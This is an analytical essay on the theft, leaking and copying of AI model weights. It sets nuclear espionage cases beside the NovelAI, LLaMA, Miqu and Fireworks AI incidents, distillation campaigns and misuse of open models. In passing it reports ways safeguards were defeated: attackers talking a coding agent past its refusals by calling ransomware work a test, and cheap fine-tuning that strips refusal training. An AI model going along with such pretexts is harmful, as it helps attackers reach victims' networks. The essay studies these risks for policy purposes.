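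Physicists underestimated how much work building a bomb would take. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them engineers. Decades later, American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new colleague needed five years to become useful. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". MacKenzie treats such testimony with some caution, because some of it came from people who were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and had an interest in saying that experience was essential.

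The missing knowledge can be very simple. Carrigan (2007) describes in *Learning to build the bomb* how Iranian engineers had everything they needed to make centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. But many of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at more than 60,000 revolutions a minute. Fabric gloves solved the problem. Carrigan thinks Iran probably lost weeks of work to the mistake, as well as the centrifuges.

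The record of other weapons programmes does not support a strong version of the theory. Staff at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, and their first two bombs still failed in 1953. But they had deliberately tried a new kind of bomb, so the failures don't show how a faithful copy would have performed. As far as MacKenzie could establish, the first tests by every other country worked.

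Britain's case is even harder to explain by tacit knowledge. Several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, so it should have had more of that knowledge than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. In 1947 Britain started its own programme to copy the same bomb, and it tested the result in 1952, a year longer than the Soviet copy took. The number of workers and the urgency of the order probably mattered more than first-hand experience.

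Designing a bomb also requires less tacit knowledge than building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret Livermore experiment in which three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons designed a bomb from unclassified sources, though they did not have to machine plutonium.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* concludes, in what seems the right judgment, that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a determined state but makes its programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures. It cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

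### The centrifuge designs that travelled

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment consortium. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that he gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974. He later helped Pakistan develop its own uranium enrichment. His conviction for the theft did not stand, and some of the best evidence against him emerged much later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. After inspectors found centrifuges of an old Urenco design in Iran and Libya, the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that the discovery strengthened the suspicion that Khan had stolen the blueprints, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel.

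Khan found his first foreign customer, Iran, in 1987, 13 years after the theft. He offered it the designs and a starter kit of components for $3 million, according to Treverton and Arms's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*. The CIA knew of the sale by 1989, but its analysts thought it was a single deal or had failed. But Khan remained Iran's main nuclear supplier through the 1990s. In 2003, 29 years after he saw the documents in the Netherlands, United Nations inspectors uncovered a large Iranian enrichment programme based on Urenco's designs.

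Khan also supplied Libya and, by his own account, North Korea, which denies it. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* explains that Khan had built a network of suppliers to buy equipment for Pakistan, then used it to sell equipment abroad. Nobody knows the full extent of the trade (Laufer, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, 2005).

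A damage assessment in 1986 would have counted one user of the designs stolen from Urenco, Pakistan. The designs kept their value for decades even though they were not especially good. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* that the model behind the first Iranian and Libyan machines "was never all that great". Khan's customers had no working centrifuge, so an outdated one was worth buying. Urenco also could not release a patch that made the stolen copies useless, as the maker of a flawed program can.

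Khan was also a more useful source than the original documents would have been, because Pakistan had already spent years finding out which parts to order and who would sell them, and his customers could buy the results as components. This was not always enough. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone in the country could have operated it. Iran had its own engineers, who got the machines working after learning to wear gloves when assembling them.

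### What theft costs a country

Estimates of what trade-secret theft costs a whole country are much weaker than those of what East Germany gained. Glitz and Meyersson quote an FBI figure of about $19 billion a year for the United States and €11.8 billion for Germany, from the consultancy Corporate Trust, and note that both are at the low end of a wide range. In 2017 the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private American group, estimated $180 billion to $540 billion a year, roughly ten to thirty times the FBI's figure. It calculated this as 1 to 3 per cent of American output. The percentages came from an earlier study, which used the scale of other illicit activities, such as tax evasion and drug trafficking, as a guide instead of data on actual thefts.

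Thefts are hard to count because many companies never learn of them, and those that find out have reasons to keep quiet. Surveys also measure rare, very large losses poorly. If researchers survey 1,000 of a country's million companies, each answer stands for 1,000 companies, so one manager's guess that a stolen design cost $20 million adds $20 billion to the estimated national total.

There is also no agreement on what to count as the value of a stolen design. It can mean the owner's research costs, the owner's lost sales or the thief's profit, and these can be very different amounts. The Stasi estimated that its industrial espionage saved about 75 million marks in research spending, but its officers put the yearly benefit at over 1.5 billion marks by the late 1980s, and Glitz and Meyersson's estimate is higher still. Glitz and Meyersson could not detect any effect on West German productivity.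 East German firms hardly competed with West German ones, so East Germany's gain was not a loss to West German firms. The loss could be much larger where the thief sells in the same markets as the victim.

### Whether a model carries its own know-how

How much a thief gained in these cases depended largely on how much work remained after the theft. For AI models, that depends on whether the weights are more like a blueprint or a finished machine. MacKenzie's contrast between tacit knowledge and computer programs suggests they are more like the machine. Each new group has to create tacit knowledge again, whereas a program, like a book, is far easier to copy than to write. Fuchs's sketch described a bomb that still had to be built. A file of weights is the model itself, and a thief with the architecture and suitable hardware can use it as its developer does, with no parts to cast, machine or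 handle carefully.

Building an AI model takes a lot of tacit knowledge, including judgements about which data to use and when a training run has gone wrong. Someone who steals the weights doesn't get that knowledge, so they could use the model without being able to train its successor. East German electronics firms ended up in roughly this position with stolen designs. An industry that relies on stolen models might also neglect its own research, as East German industries seem to have done. The missing knowledge would matter less if the stolen model were good at AI research, since it could do some of the work that its new owner cannot.

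Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, which copies fragments of DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine that anyone with a little training could run. Model weights may likewise let people with little training do many kinds of skilled work, and a thief can copy weights, unlike a laboratory machine, at almost no cost.

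It is harder to say whether the model can pass skills on to its user. If the task happens entirely on a computer, such as finding a flaw in a program, the model may do it from start to finish, and the thief may need little skill. If the task is physical, somebody still has to handle the materials. A model trained mostly on text will have learned about the gloves only if somebody wrote about them, although a good enough model might work out the cause from a description of the broken centrifuges. The weapons cases cannot settle this, because Fuchs and Khan passed on plans, which cannot answer a user's questions as a model can.

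## AI models that have leaked, been stolen or been copied

Owners have lost control of finished AI models several times since 2022. Each time, strangers had the copy running within days, whereas A. Q. Khan's customers needed years to get a stolen centrifuge design to work. The known harm has been small, but that is only slightly reassuring about frontier models, because in most of these cases a similar model was already publicly available or became so a few months later.

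### NovelAI's image generator

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction with AI, added an anime-style image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, intruders broke into the company's code repositories. Within a day or so, the models and much of the code were circulating on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. Because no single server holds the file, the owner has nobody to send an effective takedown notice to.

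Hobbyists loaded the files into a free program originally written for another image model, Stable Diffusion. Guides told newcomers to test their installation by drawing Asuka, a character from the series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, with a fixed prompt and a fixed starting number for the random noise. If the picture matched the reference image, the copy was working as it did for paying customers. NovelAI's unauthorised users could finish this test in an afternoon, whereas Soviet physicists took four years to find out whether their copy of the plutonium bomb worked.

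The thieves gained some months of specialised work, but not a whole new model. NovelAI had taken Stable Diffusion, which its developers published for anyone to download in August 2022, and trained it further on a large collection of labelled anime pictures. Hobbyists soon blended the stolen model with other models derived from Stable Diffusion by averaging their weights. If a connection has a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other, the blend uses 0.3, and surprisingly often the result produces good pictures. Anything V3, one of the most popular free anime generators of the following months, is widely believed to derive from the stolen files.

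NovelAI's loss was commercial, and nobody outside the company knows how large it was, since some of the people who used the free copy would never have subscribed. The company stayed in business and released better models.

### LLaMA's week of secrecy

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters (another word for weights). Meta reported that the version with 13 billion beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. Researchers could apply for the weights, but only for non-commercial use. About a week later someone, probably one of the approved applicants, posted a torrent of the whole family on 4chan. Another user then proposed adding the link to Meta's official code page. Meta had some websites remove copies, but people could still download the torrent.

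Training the largest LLaMA model took about a million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which would cost around $2 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The model was a raw text predictor. Given a question, it might reply with a list of similar questions, because lists of questions on the internet continue that way. On 13 March a group at Stanford University showed that this could be fixed cheaply. They used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions with good answers, for less than $500, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them for less than $100 in computing costs. They called the new model Alpaca.

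Stanford published Alpaca's data and training method but withheld its weights while it asked Meta for guidance. Anyone who had downloaded LLaMA from the torrent could still train a similar model. Within days, the programmer Eric Wang released a version that trained in about five hours on one consumer graphics card, using a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the same week, another programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, which let people run LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

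At the end of March a team led from the University of California, Berkeley followed with Vicuna, fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. The training cost about $300. To respect Meta's licence, the team published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.03. The file was useless without LLaMA's weights, but a great many people had them.

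It is hard to say how much of this was due to the leak. Universities could get LLaMA legitimately, and Alpaca and Vicuna would probably have existed anyway. But the hobbyists who turned them into dozens of variants could not have joined in without the torrent. In a leaked memo from May 2023, a Google engineer wrote that the surge in open models began when the public got hold of LLaMA. The engineer named Meta as the one clear winner, since volunteers around the world were now improving its design for free, which is an unusual outcome for the victim of a theft.

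### Feared and documented misuse of LLaMA

When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. In June 2023 two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive with similar fears. They said, for example, that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a letter in which the sender pretends to be somebody's son and asks for money.

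Within days of the leak, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubted the prediction, at least for disinformation. They argued that getting people to see and believe false stories is harder than writing them, and that a language model doesn't help much with the harder task. Their argument resembles the one about money mules, whose scarcity limits fraud.

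Most of the misuse documented since then is of other kinds. Hobbyists removed the refusals that Alpaca and Vicuna had picked up from OpenAI's models and published "uncensored" versions. *The Washington Post* reported in June 2023 that people had used LLaMA to build sexually explicit chatbots. In November 2024 Reuters described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had built it on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta called the use unauthorised and the model outdated. The researchers could have obtained such a model without the leak, so ChatBIT may not be a consequence of it.

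WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot of that period, ran on GPT-J rather than LLaMA, according to its seller in mid-2023. A volunteer group had published GPT-J openly in 2021, so criminals could get a model without safeguards two years before the LLaMA leak, though it was less capable than LLaMA.

Documented misuse surely understates the real amount, because nothing in a phishing email shows the victim whether LLaMA, ChatGPT or a person wrote it. The chance that misuse would have shown by now, called *v* in the earlier discussion of silence after a theft, is low for scam emails. It is much higher for misuse on the scale of WannaCry, and none has emerged.

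Any lasting effect of the leak is also hard to separate from the effects of Meta's own decisions. On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent appeared, Meta released Llama 2, a better model that anyone could download and most businesses could use commercially. After that, criminals gained almost nothing from having the leaked copy.

### Miqu

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous account posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Enthusiasts noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. VentureBeat reported that Miqu came close to GPT-4 on some tests. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral had built the model by training Llama 2 further, to have something to show its first customers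 quickly.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to save memory. A weight of 0.4137 might become 0.41. A quantised model needs much less hardware and answers almost as well, but it is a poor starting point for further training, because training makes adjustments smaller than the rounding. Users converted the weights back to a more precise format, which could not restore the lost digits but did allow further training. Several popular models for writing fiction and role-play were then built from the leaked copy.

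Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, a hidden pattern that can show which customer received it. The watermark helped identify the source but could not help recover the file. Mensch did not demand the file's removal, and suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster might consider giving credit. A company can be more relaxed about the leak of an old model when a newer one is nearly ready, and Mistral released its next flagship the following month.

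Another leak harmed its owner even less. In July 2024, a copy of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model appeared online a day before Meta released it publicly.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

The most recent case is also the closest to an ordinary data breach. Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies, so it holds its customers' access keys and data and sometimes their models. It disclosed two intrusions in October 2026. In the first, discovered on 6 October, somebody had used internal Fireworks credentials to read the settings of evaluation jobs, the automatic tests that customers run on their models. Customers had stored keys and tokens for other services in those settings. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks at first had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder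 got the credentials.

The second intrusion came through a supplier, a cloud company that hosted research machines for Fireworks. That company had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the intruder used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program on them. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, in a report reprinted by Claims Journal. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

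On 9 November Fireworks published the notice that mentioned "incomplete models", based on what it had learned with help from Palo Alto Networks investigators. News outlets disagreed about which intrusion had reached those models. Greig mentioned the stolen datasets straight after describing the events of 24 October, which makes their theft look like part of the second intrusion, while 杨 listed all the stolen material together. Bloomberg reported more specifically that the inquiry into the early October breach had found effects on customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete models. David and Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), which both follow the notice closely, also give those findings before turning to the second intrusion.

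The first intrusion therefore reached the weights. The second may have reached some as well, since Fireworks described its effect only as "additional customer data impact". The company's first bulletin, published on 9 October, had reported no sign of access to models. A month of investigation found that data and weights had been stolen as well as keys, so a victim's first statement that its models are safe is weak evidence that they are.

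"Incomplete" could mean that the customers had not finished training the models or that some of the files were missing. A partly trained model can often be used, though it performs worse than a finished one, whereas a model missing some of its layers is close to worthless. Either way, the models probably had limited value to anyone but their owners, because companies that use Fireworks generally fine-tune an open-weight model, which anyone can download for free. A thief would gain only the customer's adjustments, which might reveal something about the customer's business but are unlikely to add a dangerous ability.

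### What happened to the customers

Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident of their own to Fireworks. None has reported losing a model, so the customers whose weights the intruder reached remain unnamed.

On 7 October the intruder used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud storage area that Uber had built for the supplier. Uber's alarms did not go off, presumably because a correct login by a supplier looks normal. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) cites the notice that Uber filed in California, and early filings in three states listed about 7,870 people. By 17 November the known total was over 149,000, according to Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*. If fewer than 1 per cent of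 stolen records lead to fraud, as the measurements of earlier breaches suggest, there would be fewer than 1,500 victims. Uber had found no misuse by mid-November and offered the drivers free credit monitoring, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026).

Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, used Fireworks to sort its users' conversations with its AI assistant by topic. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of the breach. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Notion disconnected its systems on 3 November and, the next day, deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customers' data might be involved after all. The final set, confirmed on 8 November, contained chat transcripts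 from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's customer workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, but names or passwords pasted into a chat could still identify the writer. Notion advised affected customers to change any credentials they had typed.

The damage spread furthest at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how the intruder obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of past sessions between programmers and Cursor's AI agents, mostly from 2025. Cursor had permission to use these records for training. It should have removed every password and key from them, but it missed a few, which exposed the credentials of fewer than 0.01 per cent of its customers.

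The intruder used those credentials to get into several online services that Cursor's staff use, and from there reached old source code, customer-support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the intruder used one of these additional credentials to replace Anthropic's Claude Code, a popular extension on Cursor's marketplace, with a tampered copy. Cursor removed it after about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users had requested the affected versions, and uninstalling the extension may not have been enough to clean their machines. Cursor last saw activity from the intruder on 1 November, when it blocked them.

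A few overlooked passwords in a training dataset led, within about three weeks, to a malicious program on other companies' computers. The stolen models have led to no known harm. David cautions that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intruder was behind all three incidents, though each points to Fireworks.

### Why the intruders seem to have wanted access

Fireworks attributes the attack to a group that makes its money from LLMjacking, the theft of access to hosted AI models. Bot Mutiny could not check this claim, but the intruders' actions are consistent with it. In the first intrusion they targeted keys and tokens. In the second they ran their own program on Fireworks' machines, possibly to use the computing power.

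Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes an underground market for such credentials. According to Greig, some groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it. The buyers send their requests through an unofficial gateway, and the victim gets the bill. For example, if a stolen key allows $100,000 of use before anyone notices, and the thief resells it at a tenth of the list price, the thief would earn $10,000 without paying for hardware.

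A thief with a customer's half-trained model would have to find a buyer who wants that model and has the computers to run it, and that buyer could often get something as good for free on Hugging Face. Stolen access to a closed frontier model gives its buyer the best available answers immediately. Weights are therefore harder for such thieves to turn into money than stolen access, much as a stolen credit report is harder to turn into money than a card number.

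However, the criminals' preference for stealing access rather than weights depends on prices. It would weaken if suppliers got better at cutting off stolen keys, or if a thief found the finished weights of a model that no one could buy or download, since a rival company or government might pay a great deal for them. The behaviour of these criminals is therefore poor evidence of what an intelligence service would take from the same servers.

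### How many thefts there have been

Bengio and colleagues said they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, after the NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu incidents. This is correct only if theft is defined fairly narrowly.

| Case | How the weights got out | What escaped | What the owner confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Intruders | Finished image models | A break-in and the loss of software and source code |
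| LLaMA, March 2023 | Probably a researcher with approved access | Finished language models | That people had got round its approval process |
| Miqu, January 2024 | A customer's employee | An older language model with rounded weights | The leak and its source |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Unknown | A finished language model, a day early | Published the model itself the next day |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Intruders | Some customers' incomplete models | That the intrusion had affected the models |

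LLaMA and Miqu seem to have leaked through people whom the owners had trusted with a copy. Leaking a model this way breaks an agreement, and a lawyer might still call it theft, but it doesn't require defeating the owner's security. NovelAI is harder to exclude, because intruders broke in and the weights ended up online. The *International AI Safety Report* most likely leaves it out because the report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and NovelAI's models only drew pictures. It may also matter that the company mentioned software and source code but not the models.

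On this narrow meaning, the count before 2026 is zero. It rises to one if it includes any intrusion that took working weights, and to four if it includes every unauthorised escape of a finished model. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, which falls in between because it includes leaks but only of leading models. None of these numbers is wrong, but a risk estimate that starts from "it has never happened" uses a different definition from one that starts from the LLaMA leak.

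The Fireworks case matters for AI companies in general because Fireworks has now stated publicly that intruders reached its customers' model weights. The models were incomplete, and published accounts differ on whether the intruders copied them or only had access, so the case may not count as theft under a strict definition. It did not involve a frontier developer's weights. The closest link was Cursor, which belongs to SpaceX, the owner of the Grok models, but Cursor says the intruder did not affect SpaceX's other AI products. In July 2026, an intruder at Hugging Face reached internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models.

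By early December 2026 no frontier developer had disclosed a theft of its weights. As with stolen records, the lack of disclosures is some evidence that criminals haven't stolen any, but very little evidence that an intelligence service hasn't. A developer might also not know that its weights had been stolen. Even though Fireworks was already looking, it needed a month and an outside firm to find out that intruders had reached its customers' models.

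### Copying a model by asking it questions

Alpaca and Vicuna started as raw weights from Meta. Their developers taught them to answer questions by training them on text from OpenAI's systems. This technique, called distillation, requires putting many questions to the stronger model but doesn't require breaking into its developer's systems. OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models, and Stanford gave that as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research.

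In February 2026 American developers accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the companies allegedly used resellers who ran large networks of accounts, mixed the traffic with ordinary customers' requests and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. MiniMax was still distilling Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

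The requests were more repetitive than normal use and had a different purpose. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. A student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone, which is why developers usually hide their models' full reasoning. In the same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek staff had found ways round its access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

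By September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had made the same accusation in the joint advisory on six China-based firms described earlier. The advisory gives the accusation more weight than the developers' own statements do, because the developers compete with the firms they accuse and had been asking Washington for tighter controls on chip exports. But the details come largely from the developers' logs, which outsiders cannot examine.

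### How much ability copying transfers

Early research suggested that distillation copied style more than substance. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley, fine-tuned LLaMA and other small models on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters at first judged the imitations about as good as ChatGPT. The imitations sounded confident and well organised, but their facts were often wrong. More targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

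DeepSeek's own work, published in January 2025, gave a more impressive result for reasoning. The company used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train a smaller open model from Alibaba, another Chinese developer. On a hard American school mathematics competition, the smaller model got about 72 per cent of the problems right, compared with about 80 per cent for R1, which is some twenty times larger. A model of the same small size trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, got 47 per cent.

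The two findings are compatible. Alibaba's model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge, check its steps and try another approach when the first one failed. The Berkeley imitations lacked the knowledge, and training on as much as 150 million tokens of imitation data did not supply it. Distillation therefore helps a company most when it already has a strong model, as the accused Chinese firms do. Similarly, the East German industries that gained most from stolen designs were those already close to the Western level.

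On that evidence, the exchanges Anthropic counted for the three firms would have had very different effects. DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples in its own experiment, and would add little to the training of a large model. MiniMax's 13 million are about sixteen times the number in that experiment, enough to shape how a model writes code or uses tools. Even so, if each exchange held 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 26 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the amount Meta used to train LLaMA. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the Chinese models' quality came from these exchanges, because the companies also spent heavily on their own research and published some of it.

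DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to journalists' questions about Anthropic's report. DeepSeek did answer an earlier version of the charge, which OpenAI made in January 2025. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, the company said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's output, but that R1's underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible. Chatbot text was common online by then, which makes it hard to prove distillation from resemblance alone. DeepSeek's explanation does not answer Anthropic's allegation, which rests on account records and concerns a later period.

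For the developer, the main difference from a theft of weights is that it can act against the copying while it happens, by closing accounts, slowing down suspicious users, hiding more of the model's reasoning or verifying customers' identities. The copier has to keep querying the model and start again with each new one. A thief with the weights could train a student model on as many answers as they had the computing power to generate, with the full reasoning visible and no one monitoring the traffic.

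## What openly released models show about unrestricted weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the same controls that a thief escapes, such as monitoring and account bans. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, developers lose these controls permanently on release. Safeguards inside the weights do not last long either. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the refusal training of the largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics card and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests.

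The open-weight models released since 2022 provide evidence of what people do with unrestricted weights. Releasing a model openly most resembles a theft followed by a public leak like LLaMA's. If a thief keeps the weights private, far fewer people can misuse them, though those people may be more capable.

### Sexual images

The best counts of misuse are for image models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, studied one dark-web forum in September 2023 where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke British law. According to the IWF, offenders mainly used open models, above all Stable Diffusion, because they could run them offline without a company monitoring them. Some had fine-tuned a model on photographs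 of known victims to make new images of them.

The IWF confirmed 51 reports containing illegal AI-generated images in 2023 and 245 in 2024. The 2024 reports held 7,644 images and a few videos. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These growth rates are unreliable because analysts look harder for a problem once they know about it, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise in videos. AI material was still a small share of the total in 2024, when the IWF confirmed abuse images on 291,273 web pages, about 1,200 for every AI report.

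Hobbyists have also used open image models to make sexual pictures of adults without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford University counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants, each built to imitate a particular person. Most were small add-ons to an open model, like those that let people fine-tune LLaMA at home. Making one took about 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a good home computer. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 per cent of them depicted women. The download count gives only a rough sense of scale, because it doesn't measure how many images people made, and some people who downloaded a variant never made a sexual one. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, the largest site for such variants, stopped hosting models of real people in May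 2025, but it could not remove the copies that people already had.

Hosted products can do as much damage when their safeguards are poor. In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, its built-in AI, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualised" is a much looser standard than the IWF's legal one, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. X was able to restrict the feature, and did so within weeks, but no one can do that to Stable Diffusion.

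### Hacking and fraud

Misuse of language models is harder to count. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Much of what outsiders know comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned.

These reports mostly describe people doing familiar things faster. Google's threat analysts wrote in January 2025 that government hackers were using Gemini for research, translation and fixing code, and were more productive but had gained no new abilities. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in October 2025, after reporting on more than 40 networks of abusive accounts in about 20 months. Anthropic's reports from the same year were more worrying. In August it described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write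 the extortion demands. In the autumn it reported an espionage campaign that *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, describes as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers tried about 30 targets and got into a few.

All of those people used hosted models, but this is weak evidence of how many others use open ones, because an AI company can see its own customers but not a criminal running a downloaded model. Investigators do find open models in use when they obtain attackers' own files or malware. In 2025 Google described PROMPTSTEAL, a program that Russian military hackers had used in Ukraine. It used Qwen, a Chinese open model, to write the commands that searched a victim's computer for documents. Even then, the hackers reached the model through Hugging Face's hosting service, which could have blocked them. The group that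 exploited the PHP flaws in October 2026 had a hacking tool set up for DeepSeek and Kimi, both open, alongside Claude Code.

The Aurora ransomware gang is a clear case of criminals who preferred a hosted product. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* summarises six weeks of the gang's session logs from April and May 2026, which the security firm Gambit found on exposed infrastructure. The operator used Cursor's agent, an AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, against ten organisations. Reuters confirmed that the gang had breached at least seven companies. The agent ran Claude Sonnet, and its tasks included scanning a victim's network and installing remote access software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* lists these tasks and notes that the agent did not always succeed.

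Cursor's agent refused some of Aurora's requests at first. *AI coding agent as a tool for real attacks* cites Gambit's Eyal Sela, who told Reuters that the hackers almost always got past a refusal by insisting that the work was a test. The gang could have used free models that would have refused less often, but it chose a commercial tool whose owner could have closed the gang's account, probably because the tool was better and came ready to use.

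Running a large open model is also expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of more than 40 high-end home graphics cards. Most users of such a model therefore rent it from a company, so they again depend on a supplier who could cut them off. This obstacle is temporary for any given level of ability. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year.

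Criminals have little need for their own copy of a model's weights as long as they can get past the safeguards on hosted tools by claiming that a request is only a test. If those safeguards improve, demand for unrestricted copies, published or stolen, should rise.

Getting paid remains difficult for some AI-assisted hackers, as it was for thieves of bank passwords. Lawfare describes one person who breached nine Mexican government agencies within weeks with help from several language models, and another, in Ethiopia, who hacked at least 14 companies. Both were very successful at breaking in but struggled to make money from it. Lawfare contrasts them with DragonForce and FulcrumSec, groups that already knew how to negotiate a ransom and had sometimes received one. If that holds generally, AI will first increase the income of criminals who already have a way to make money from break-ins.

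### The case for openness in 2024

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that anyone who calls an open model dangerous should first establish how much of the harm existing tools already make possible, and how well existing defences cope with it. Only then can a researcher measure the marginal risk and ask how hard it would be to defend against what the model adds. They were objecting to the assumption, made in many warnings about open models when LLaMA leaked, that whatever a model could do was new.

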